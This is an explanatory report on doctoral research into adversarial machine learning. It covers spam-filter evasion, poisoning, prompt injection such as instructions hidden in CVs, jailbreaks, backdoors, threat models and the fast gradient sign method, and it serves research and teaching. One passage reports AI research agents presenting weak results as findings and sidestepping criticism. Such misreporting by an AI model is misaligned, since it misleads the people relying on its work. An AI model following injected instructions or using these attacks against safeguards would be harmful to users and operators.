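# Doctoral Research on How People Deceive and Game AI Systems

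## How people deceive AI systems, and what a doctorate on it involves

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately cause machine learning systems to make mistakes, and how to build systems that resist such attempts. These people include spammers, malware authors, loan applicants and anyone else who gains from a wrong automated decision. The field is a little over twenty years old and draws on machine learning and computer security. Doctoral students do much of its experimental work.

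### A spam message that gets through

A spammer can get a blocked message past a filter by adding words common in ordinary mail, without changing the sales pitch. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words that takes. Daniel Lowd was a graduate student at the time. The case is simple and can illustrate most of the field's vocabulary.

The filter is a **classifier**, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate. From messages that users have already labelled it learns a weight for every word, positive if the word is commoner in spam and negative if it is commoner in legitimate mail. To judge a new message it adds up the weights of the words it finds:

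$$s(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is that word's weight, and $b$ is a constant that reflects how common spam is overall. The sum $s(x)$ is the **score**, and the filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a **decision threshold**. A lower threshold blocks more spam but also more legitimate mail, so whoever runs the filter has to trade one error against the other. Lowd and Meek set their threshold so that the filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate messages, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

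They trained two common kinds of spam filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. They then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. On that scale, adding words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through. The average negative weight in the naive Bayes filter was about −0.024, so a spammer who knew which words had negative weights would need to add about forty typical ones.

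A spammer does not know which words will help a message get past the filter, and how many he has to add depends on what he can find out. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much real spam already contained random words. Words that were frequent in public text and rare in public spam worked much better, and a spammer who could send test messages to the filter and see which it blocked needed even fewer words.

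| What the spammer does | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text, best source | 112 | 149 |
| Sends test messages, quick search | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Sends test messages, thorough search | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter on ordinary mail, but it was also the one that nine words could defeat, because it put a lot of weight on a few features. Testing a filter's accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't measure how well it resists a determined person.

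The **loss** is a number that measures how wrong a model's output is on a labelled example, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A **gradient** lists how fast a result changes when each quantity it depends on changes a little. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. An attacker can use the gradient of the score with respect to the input to learn which changes to a message move the score most. For the spam filter above, this gradient is the list of word weights, which is the same for every message, so one good word list works for a whole mailing. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, so the attacker has to compute it again for each one.

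Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found to work. The attacks based on test messages had cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and almost 100%. After the filters were retrained on doctored messages, the attacks cut it by at most 0.15%. But the retest used the same attacks that had supplied the retraining data, and nobody searched for new words to use against the retrained filters. Lowd and Meek write that they assume "(and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can search.

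### Evasion, poisoning, prompt injection and gaming

The spammer is practising **evasion**, which means altering an input at the time of use so that a trained model misjudges it. The reworded message is an **adversarial example**, an input chosen to make a model get it wrong. Ian Goodfellow, who coined that term, noted in a lecture that its use had since drifted. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers a definition based on intent. Under this definition, the change need not be small or invisible, the model's output is judged against the correct answer rather than what a human would see, and the attempt may fail. Failed attempts are included because otherwise every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100%.

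**Poisoning** means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. If a group of accomplices keeps clicking "not spam" on a company's bulk mail, and the email provider retrains its spam filter on those clicks, the new filter will let the mail through without any rewording.

**Prompt injection** targets language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on in the same stream of text. Someone puts instructions in that material to redirect what the model does. For example, a job applicant might hide instructions in a CV for the model that screens applications.

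**Gaming** means changing one's data or behaviour to get a better decision from a model without changing what the model is meant to measure. Suppose a credit score penalises a card that is close to its limit. A borrower who spreads the same debt over three cards the week before applying will score better but be no more likely to repay. Every figure he submits is true, and he may have broken no rule, but the lender wrongly takes the figures to mean that he is a safer borrower. A borrower who pays off the debt is also responding to the scoring rule, but he isn't gaming it, because having less debt makes him more likely to repay a new loan.

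The closest thing to an official vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks and countermeasures. The OECD's summary of it puts evasion and poisoning under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI. The summary does not include gaming, which has its own literature with roots in economics and learning theory. Researchers who study gaming and those who study attacks cite each other less than their subjects would suggest.

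The rest of this report is mainly about evasion and gaming, in which a person changes the input to a model that has already been trained. It also discusses poisoning and prompt injection where they bear on the same questions.

### A short history, from spam filters to language models

In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field's beginning to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could defeat a linear spam filter, the kind described above that adds up weights. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon after. In 2005, spammers began putting their messages in attached images, which text filters could not read. Providers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers added visual noise to defeat it. Filters that learned from the look of the image came next.

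Around 2010 some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested one that detected malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. They could not rigorously explain why the classifier was so robust. According to Biggio and Roli, it was not very robust, and the attack mostly failed because it suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one.

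The same two researchers then joined the group that developed a better attack. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) followed the gradient of the classifier's score. Using 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, and only adding content, they got past a linear detector almost every time with 5 to 10 additions. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade because their score hardly changed over large regions, which left the search no slope to follow. Adding a term that drew the search towards legitimate files evaded the networks too, so for the second time that year, a model had seemed secure only because the attack had failed.

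Later in 2013, a second group arrived at gradient-based attacks while trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter a network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the object or its background to change visibly. The changes were almost invisible, and the search found one for every image tried on every network studied. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time when noise made the images barely legible, while much weaker changes found by the search reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks, though the share in the digit experiments ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of models.

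Interest grew enormously after that paper, and many newcomers took it for the start of the subject. Biggio and Roli object that much of the later work rediscovered what security researchers already knew. They have a stake in this because they belonged to the earlier group, but Goodfellow, who belonged to the other, also describes the two discoveries as concurrent and says Biggio and colleagues published first. Both groups were studying the same weakness. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that people were treating it as a flaw of deep networks when linear classifiers have it too. The image problem still lacks a settled theoretical explanation, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt at one.

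Research has most recently turned to language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that progress had been slow even on the toy problem of small changes to an input, and that weak evaluations often held it back. It argues that the new problems are harder to state, solve and measure because a general-purpose language model has no single task on which one could define an error. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but a student choosing a topic now has to consider it.

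### Between machine learning and security

Machine learning traditionally assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same source as its training data and are drawn independently of each other. Goodfellow points out that an attacker can break both assumptions by sending inputs unlike anything in the training data and by repeating any input that causes a mistake. A model with an average error rate of 1% can therefore fail every time on the input an attacker chooses to repeat.

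Computer security researchers start with the attacker and consider the worst case, but their usual methods do not fully carry over to machine learning. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that a statistical model's behaviour is always somewhat uncertain, so a defender who sees odd results may be unable to tell an attack from a new but genuine phenomenon. A conventional program that accepts a wrong password has a bug that someone can find and fix, whereas a classifier that lets one spam message through may be working as designed.

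The work requires training in both machine learning and security, and researchers publish it in both fields. The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The main security conferences are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. The AISec workshop, held with CCS, has covered the overlap between the fields since the 2000s, and the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) has been dedicated to the subject since 2023. Papers on gaming often appear instead at ACM EC, which covers economics and computation, or ACM FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability.

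The choice of venue matters because reviewers at different venues have different habits. *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, reports on a 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany that brought the two communities together. One speaker, Giovanni Apruzzese, said leading security conferences had rejected a paper of his four times before a journal accepted it. Each time, reviewers complained that details about the data were missing. He said the details were in the appendix and the data came from outside the benchmarks that reviewers knew. This is one author's account, from a talk he called very informal, but anyone who works on an unfamiliar application should expect something similar.

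### What the doctorate consists of

A doctorate in computing is a period of supervised research that ends with a thesis and an examination. In much of Europe it takes three or four years and follows a master's degree. American programmes usually take five or six years and start with coursework.

Doctoral work is organised into papers, and a student typically writes three or more on one theme. The first might show that a class of malware detectors fails against a certain attacker, the second might explain why, and the third might present a detector that does better. The supervisor, an established researcher, helps to pick the problem, criticises the experiments and drafts, and is usually a co-author.

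Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, where papers go through full review. Authors submit a paper anonymously by a fixed deadline. Several researchers in the field read and score it, the authors reply in writing, and a committee decides. Large conferences reject most submissions, and authors normally revise a rejected paper for the next suitable deadline. A single paper can easily spend a year in this cycle. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Antonio Emanuele Cinà, then a doctoral candidate, and Maura Pintor complained that the pressure to publish had pushed research in the area to favour quantity over quality.

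In many departments the thesis consists of the candidate's papers, reworked as chapters, with an introduction that states their common question and a conclusion that answers it. Because the papers have several authors, the candidate has to say which parts are his or her own. Examiners read the thesis and question the candidate. In Britain this happens in private, usually with one examiner from the university and one from outside. Dutch and Nordic universities hold a public defence. In the United States, a committee that includes the supervisor decides whether the candidate passes. Examiners can challenge work that a conference has already accepted. If reviewers admired a safeguard in the candidate's second year but a new attack has broken it by the fourth, the examiners may ask about it.

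The student, the supervisor and the examiner therefore need to know how to produce a finding that holds up when someone tries harder to overturn it, and what they can conclude from it about systems in use.

Lowd and Meek concluded from their spam study that no spam filter is safe. A year later, a practitioner's review in Virus Bulletin, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), cited their work as evidence that adding random or common words to spam was ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. The same experiments support both statements, because the result depends on how the spammer picks the words. The filters in those experiments had learned from Hotmail users' labels, but they were research models. A mail service may combine a filter's score with other checks, and the study did not measure how many added words it would take to get spam past the combination.

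## Choosing a research question

A student who decides to work on spam filters has a subject but not yet a question. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google and known for breaking other researchers' defences, gave three reasons for studying attacks in his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*. A researcher may want to improve a model's general robustness, its robustness against the worst possible attack, or its robustness against practical attacks. Each reason leads to a different project, even on the same filter.

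### Three reasons to study attacks

A student interested in general robustness might ask whether a filter trained on last year's mail still works when people write about new subjects or in another language. This question applies even when nobody is attacking the filter. The student would use attacks only to find out what the filter relies on, and would mainly measure its accuracy on several kinds of ordinary mail.

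To study worst-case robustness, the student sets a **perturbation budget**, the largest change an attacker may make, and asks how much damage a perfect attacker could do within it. If the budget is ten added words and the filter adds up word weights, the student can calculate the answer exactly, because the best words to add are the ten with the most negative weights that the message doesn't already contain. This method doesn't work for a neural network, so the student has to search for the most damaging change or prove that no damaging change exists.

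In a project on practical attacks, the student studies the spammer's situation. She finds out how many test accounts the spammer can open before the mail service notices, what other checks his message has to pass, and whether a delivered message earns more than it costs him. The result might be an estimate of the cost per delivered message.

A good answer to one of these questions may be useless for another. A proof that no ten added words can get a spam message past a filter would not have stopped the spammers who moved their text into images in 2005. A service that closes test accounts quickly may keep spammers out even if its classifier would do badly against a perfect attacker.

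Carlini was gloomy about the field's record. Computer-generated images had improved enormously between 2014 and 2022, while neural networks in 2022 were still about as easy to fool as in 2013. He argued that the difficulty of defence could not fully explain this, since cryptographers had arrived at a nearly perfect cipher in less than six years, while his own field was still publishing defences that undergraduates could break after more than six. He credited the field with learning to evaluate defences properly, at least when researchers try hard, and with proofs of robustness for classifiers of ordinary photographs, which surprised him. He thought the field still had a chance with practical attacks, and he asked for more attacks on practical systems and more defences for them.

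### Why language models make harder topics

Many students now want to work on language models. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini et al., 2025) makes the detailed case for the warning above that adversarial problems with these models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones with images.

Defining the problem is harder for chatbots than for image classifiers because there is often no clear line between success and failure. An image classifier either names the object correctly or it doesn't, and a researcher can limit the attacker to changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. There is also no natural limit on the input, because some answers should never appear whatever the user types. Researchers don't agree on which inputs count as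 attacks. For example, a model that repeats a harmful sentence on request has produced harmful text, but this reveals nothing about its weaknesses.

Searching for attacks automatically is harder with text than with images because text is made of separate words. An attacker can alter an image in tiny steps that follow the gradient, but can't change a word by a tiny amount. Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still found stronger attacks on language models than automated search did. This difficulty also hurts defenders, who need a supply of strong attacks to train and test against.

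Defences are hard to evaluate because one that refuses every request can look perfect, and no single test shows how useful the model still is. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, but attackers can fool the judge too. Companies also update their models without notice, so other teams may not be able to repeat an experiment.

Rando and colleagues sort these problems into seven types: defining success, bounding the attack, defining the limits of the training data, searching for attacks, building principled defences, measuring harm and usefulness, and reproducing results. They then mark which apply in each of six research areas.

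| Research area | What someone is trying to do | Difficulties marked | Difficulties not marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Get a model to produce content that its developer tries to prevent | 6 | Delimiting data |
| Un-finetunable models | Publish a model that others cannot retrain for harmful uses | 5 | Delimiting data, reproducing results |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Plant training data that changes a model's behaviour, sometimes only when a trigger appears | 7 | None |
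| Prompt injection | Redirect a model through material it reads | 6 | Delimiting data |
| Membership inference | Find out whether a particular record was in the training data | 3 | Bounding attacks, searching for attacks, principled defences, measuring harm and usefulness |
| Unlearning | Make a trained model lose chosen knowledge | 6 | Reproducing results |

The number of marks is a poor guide to how hard a project will be. Poisoning has all seven, but for a student the cost of the experiments may matter more than any of them. A proper experiment requires training the model twice, with and without the planted data, and a single training run of a large language model can cost millions of dollars. Membership inference has only three marks, but one of them is for a fundamental problem. A model may know the plot of Harry Potter from reviews and fan discussions without having seen the book, so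 it is unclear what it would mean to show that the book was in the training data.

Unlearning used to have an exact definition: a model that has unlearned a record should be indistinguishable from one that never saw it. Researchers now want to remove whole topics, such as dangerous knowledge about bioweapons, while keeping the rest of biology, and nobody has an equally exact definition for that. With un-finetunable models, the attacker can change the model as well as the input. Prompt injection looks more promising than its six marks suggest. Rando and colleagues mark defining success as one of its difficulties, but they also write that the attacker's goal is often clear. For example, a researcher can check whether the model sent an email it should not have sent.

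Rando and colleagues discuss four views that conflict with theirs. Some researchers think the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, which are bound to be messier. That may well be true, but a problem can be worth solving and still be too vague for anyone to tell whether they have solved it. Others think jailbreaks are a simpler problem, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain answers in every context, while an image classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever calling a cat guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that a chatbot can reveal the same knowledge in many forms, including as answers to a series of harmless-looking questions.

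Many companies think that several imperfect safeguards together may reduce failures enough. Rando and colleagues accept that this approach has protected users, but object that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. Their objection is about what researchers can learn and is not evidence that the safeguards fail. Finally, many people point out that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true on average but see almost no improvement in the worst case.

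Some researchers recommend that every paper state whether it documents a real security weakness or tries to advance scientific understanding. An attack on a real product can be worth publishing even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. For work on scientific understanding, they prefer small, formal problems, and I would add that a student can finish one.

### Attack or defence

A student also has to decide whether to work on attacks or defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards attack research too much. Youqian Zhang collected 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which organise what a field already knows, and sorted the works they cite into attacks and defences. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1.

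The ratio of attack to defence papers depends heavily on the venue. It was 2.10 to 1 at security venues (189 attacks, 90 defences) and 1.12 to 1 at AI venues (332 and 297). USENIX Security had 3.5 attack papers for every defence paper, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defences than attacks. The computer vision conferences had much higher ratios, from 4.64 to 1 at CVPR to 17 to 1 at ECCV. These figures are not acceptance rates, because nobody counted the rejected defence papers.

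Zhang also counted attacks and defences in a further set of surveys and could compute a ratio of attacks to defences for 15 of them. The mean ratio was 2.15, and the range was 0.31 to 5.13. A mean of ratios exaggerates the imbalance, since a survey with five attacks per defence raises it far more than one with five defences per attack lowers it. Adding up the papers in those 15 surveys gives 627 attacks and 374 defences, or 1.68 to 1. Zhang's appendix also lists a survey on unlearning with 14 attacks and 68 defences but gives no ratio for it. Including it would lower the mean to about 2.03.

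The choice of reviews matters even more. One review of black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only a model's outputs, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on proofs of robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Adding a few more reviews of either kind could change the overall ratio considerably. Zhang acknowledges that citations show how reviewers represent a field rather than everything it produces. The labels also depend on judgement. Annotators worked from titles, the reviews' descriptions and sometimes abstracts. They labelled papers that had both an attack and a defence by their main contribution, and left out papers that fitted neither label. Zhang reports no measure of how often two annotators would agree.

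His explanation is more useful to a student than the exact ratio. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model, and every new product is a new target. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model slow or inaccurate, and someone may still break it a year later. Making a defence usable can also take engineering that a university group can't do, and companies that do it often keep the results private. These causes are all plausible, but citation counts can't show how much each contributed to the imbalance.

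Zhang considers two objections. The first is that a young field may need more attacks because researchers have to know how systems fail before they can protect them. He replies that the gap opened around 2016 and widened as the field grew, when one would expect it to narrow, although he allows that some newer areas may still need mostly attacks. The second is that there are plenty of defences but too few people turning them into working protection. Zhang largely accepts this and extends his appeal to include engineering, deployment and maintenance. He doesn't say how conferences or funders should change the incentives.

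### Picking a problem

In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) advises researchers to worry less about the type of paper and more about whether anyone needs it. He suggests judging a contribution by how many months would pass before someone else made it, and looking for work that suits one's particular combination of skills. He writes that his own strength is bringing order to a confused area that others have opened up, and that he moves on once the area matures.

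Two of his habits would help almost any student. Before starting, he writes the conclusion he could draw if every experiment went perfectly, and drops the project if that conclusion would only repeat the results. He then begins with the part most likely to fail, because familiar parts are more comfortable to start with but show little about whether the idea works.

Carlini starts about five papers for every one he finishes. A student with three or four years to write a thesis can't do the same, but could try five ideas for a week each. Carlini readily admits that his judgement is less reliable than his prizes might suggest. *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (Carlini, 2024) is his old list of ideas, with comments. He had pursued about one in five, which led to nearly ten papers. In 2017 he considered planting a backdoor in a neural network and decided that it probably wouldn't be interesting.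 Another group published the idea later that year, and it became a research area. A less fashionable entry, on networks whose output can only rise when their inputs rise, became the last chapter of his thesis.

In the 2026 essay, Carlini says he is better at breaking image defences than he was ten years ago. But he thinks the world needs no more papers on attacking image classifiers, the subject that made his reputation, because researchers have "thoroughly explored" it. This seems to contradict the advice he gave with Rando and colleagues, who present small changes to images as the model of a well-defined problem.

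The two positions are compatible. Rando and colleagues also say that the image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Another demonstration that an image classifier fails would add little, but an explanation of why it fails, or a defence that lasts, would still be new. A student working on the image problem can also run experiments on one machine, compare the results with years of earlier work and find out quickly when an idea is wrong. Rando and colleagues argue that a field that can't make progress on problems like this has little hope with vaguer ones. The student may still solve a puzzle that no attacker cares about, so it helps to say at the outset what could be learned from a solution about other systems.

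### What AI agents can already do

A student choosing a topic in 2026 also has to ask how much of the work AI could do. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents can break image defences without help. An agent here is a language model that can write and run code, look at the results and decide what to do next.

To build the test, the team searched 612,495 papers and found 211 that described sufficiently different defences and came with code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which the team added 24 tidy ones from a self-study course. Anyone planning to compare a new method with ten older ones should allow time to find the old code and get it running.

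The agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to return altered images. It has broken the defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half of what it was on the originals. A program can check this without any information about the agent's method.

In the early results, agents struggled more with the code than with the ideas. The best agent on real defences, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 running in the required form, obtained a gradient from 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version didn't have. In the version of the paper published in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences.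 Those agents are now more than a year old, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

Agents have since moved from applying known attacks to improving them. In *Claudini*, a 2026 conference paper, agents started with more than 30 earlier methods and a fixed computing budget, and devised attack algorithms that outperformed existing ones against language models.

AI agents have done much worse when there was no score for them to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, one about personas and one about TabPFN, a model for tabular data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference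 submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, similar to the human researchers', but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went similarly.

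Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and had their own answers in mind. Still, the contrast with attack research is informative. Agents do well where a program can score each attempt, and a clear score also makes a topic manageable for a student. A student who picks such a topic should expect to use agents for much of the searching, and expect competitors to do the same. The student still has to decide which attacker to study and notice when an experiment can't answer the question.

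### Three topics compared

Suppose a student is considering three projects:

- How often must a spam filter retrain to stay ahead of a spammer who searches for new words after every update? Lowd and Meek left this open.
- Can job applicants improve their ranking in a commercial CV-screening service by hiding instructions in their CVs?
- When people learn how a program scores their work, do they improve the work or only the score?

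The scores below are illustrative judgements. A 3 means no serious obstacle, and a 1 means an obstacle that could sink the project.

| | Retrained spam filter | Hidden text in CVs | Disclosed scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable success | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Access to the system | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Computing cost | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Result outlasts one model version | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 11 |

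The spam project is cheap because the student can train the filter on public email collections and count the messages that get through. The words that get spam past the filter will soon be out of date, but the relation between how often the filter is retrained and the spammer's costs may hold for other filters of the same kind. The student would not learn how a large mail service performs.

For the CV project, the student can easily measure success by submitting the same CV with and without the hidden text and comparing the ranks. But the company can change its model during the study without telling anyone. Using a downloadable model would solve this, because other researchers could run exactly the same version later. Access would then score 3 and durability perhaps 2, for a total of 10, but the student could no longer claim to have tested the commercial service.

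The scoring project needs a separate measure of quality, such as grades from experts who haven't seen the program's score. The project needs little computing, and a new model version won't change how people respond to a rule, although a larger reward might. The table leaves out participants' pay and the months it can take to recruit them.

With two projects tied on 11, the student can follow Carlini's advice and try the riskiest part of each. For the spam filter, that means retraining once on doctored messages and searching again. If the search finds no new words that work, there is no race to measure. For the scoring rule, it means running a pilot with perhaps twenty people, half of whom learn the rule. If those who learn it work the same way as the others, the student should find out whether they understood it before paying for two hundred more participants.

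## Defining the attacker and constructing an evasion attack

Whichever topic the student picks, she has to describe what the attacker wants, knows and can do before she can run an attack. This description is called the **threat model**. Without one, a claim that an attack succeeds 90% of the time means little, because a spammer who can send ten test messages faces a quite different problem from one who has a copy of the filter.

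### Writing a threat model

What counts as success depends on the attacker's goal. An **untargeted** attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a **targeted** attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

An attacker may know everything about a model or almost nothing. A **white-box** attacker can see the model's internals, including its weights. A **black-box** attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, which may be a full list of scores or just a label. Many real attackers fall in between. They may know what kind of model a company uses, or have some of the same training data.

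The threat model also has to state which changes the attacker may make to an input, how many queries he can send before someone notices, and how much money, time and skill the attack requires. Researchers easily forget these resources, but a real attacker will drop a clever method if a crude one requires less.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a pirate who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid. A model compares live streams with the original and shuts down copies. The table compares the pirate with the attacker in a typical image experiment. The pirate's goal and permitted changes come from the paper, and the other entries for the pirate are illustrative guesses.

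| | Typical image experiment | Pirate stream |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any answer except "copy" |
| Knowledge | The whole model | Whether the stream stays up |
| Permitted changes | At most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel | Anything viewers will tolerate, such as cropping or a wide border |
| Queries | Unlimited | One per account |
| Cost | Computing time | New accounts, and viewers who leave when the stream stops |

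The order of moves also matters. If the attacker settles on a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a model to recognise them. If the defender goes first, the attacker can study the finished model and adapt. Gilmer and colleagues think some of the field's disputes over broken defences arose because researchers never stated which order they assumed. In spam filtering the two sides take turns, so a student who studies retraining has to state how long each turn lasts.

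### Why researchers use a small pixel budget

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, often without stating them. Under these rules, the researcher draws a correctly labelled image at random, and the attacker may alter it only within a small perturbation budget. A **norm** measures the size of the alteration. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L0 norm is the number of values changed.

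They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey such rules, and sorted the cases they found by what the attacker may submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | No convincing example found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | Pirate stream of a boxing match |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | Disguise to get past face recognition while guards watch |
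| Any input that carries a certain content | Spam, malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

None of these attacks depended on an undetectable change, although subtlety often helps attackers deny what they did or use a method for longer. Some papers suggested that a criminal could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum. Gilmer and colleagues point out that ordinary forgery already works without machine learning, and that a bank will reverse the payment sooner if the cheque visibly shows a different amount from the one paid. Similarly, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

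Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but changes most of its pixel values, so the norm of the change is large. Two altered images can be equally far from the original in the L2 norm even though one looks unchanged and the other looks badly degraded.

To show how much the rules matter, Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken this defence within its max-norm budget. When they let the attacker change background pixels by any amount, provided the digit stayed legible, the defended model's accuracy fell to zero. An even cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

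An attacker can also submit unaltered images and wait for the model to make a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many defences against small changes to images reduce a model's accuracy on unaltered ones, which makes this attack more likely to succeed.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors, who argued that a model with more errors overall should be easier to attack. He replied that it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it, and use it against other models. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison, a defended model was the better choice, despite its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, only if attackers of the expected kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

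Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed small budgets in 2014 as a toy problem, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best defences were trained directly to do well on the toy problem and didn't seem to carry over. A student can still use it to compare algorithms or study why models fail. But if she wants to claim that a service is secure, she needs a threat model based on that service.

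### A linear classifier with 1,000 inputs

Small changes can have a large effect on a classifier that adds up weighted inputs, as the spam filter does. Suppose an image classifier of this kind has 1,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. It answers "cat" if the score is above zero, and a clean picture scores +1.2.

The attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. He darkens every input with a positive weight and brightens every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.031, or about 0.00157, but all 1,000 together lower it by about 1.57, to −0.37, and the classifier no longer outputs "cat". In steps of 1/255, the smallest limit that would have worked is 7/255.

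If the attacker instead picks the direction of each change at random, most of the effects cancel. The score then typically moves by about 0.00157 × √1,000, or 0.05. He needs a shift 24 times as large, which random changes will almost never produce.

In general, with $n$ inputs, weights of size $m$ and a budget of $\epsilon$ per input, the worst change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$ and a random one by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The worst change therefore moves the score about $\sqrt{n}$ times as far. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so $\sqrt{n}$ is about 388.

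This comparison holds the size of the weights fixed, whereas a model with more inputs usually gives each one less weight. If the weights shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the effect of random changes stays constant, but the effect of the worst change still grows with $\sqrt{n}$. The example also ignores the limits of the brightness scale. A black pixel can't get darker, so on a real picture the attacker would lose part of the 1.57.

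### From one gradient step to many

Close to a given image, a neural network's loss behaves roughly like a weighted sum. Let $L(x, y)$ be the loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$, and let $\delta$ be the attacker's change. Then

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $\delta_i$ between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$. Each term depends on only one pixel value, so he can choose them separately. If $g_i$ is positive he takes $+\epsilon$, and if it is negative he takes $-\epsilon$. The altered image is

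$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

This is the **fast gradient sign method**, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced. It takes one gradient computation. The attacker then moves any value outside the brightness scale to the nearest valid one, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. For a targeted attack, he computes the loss for the label he wants and steps in the direction that reduces it.

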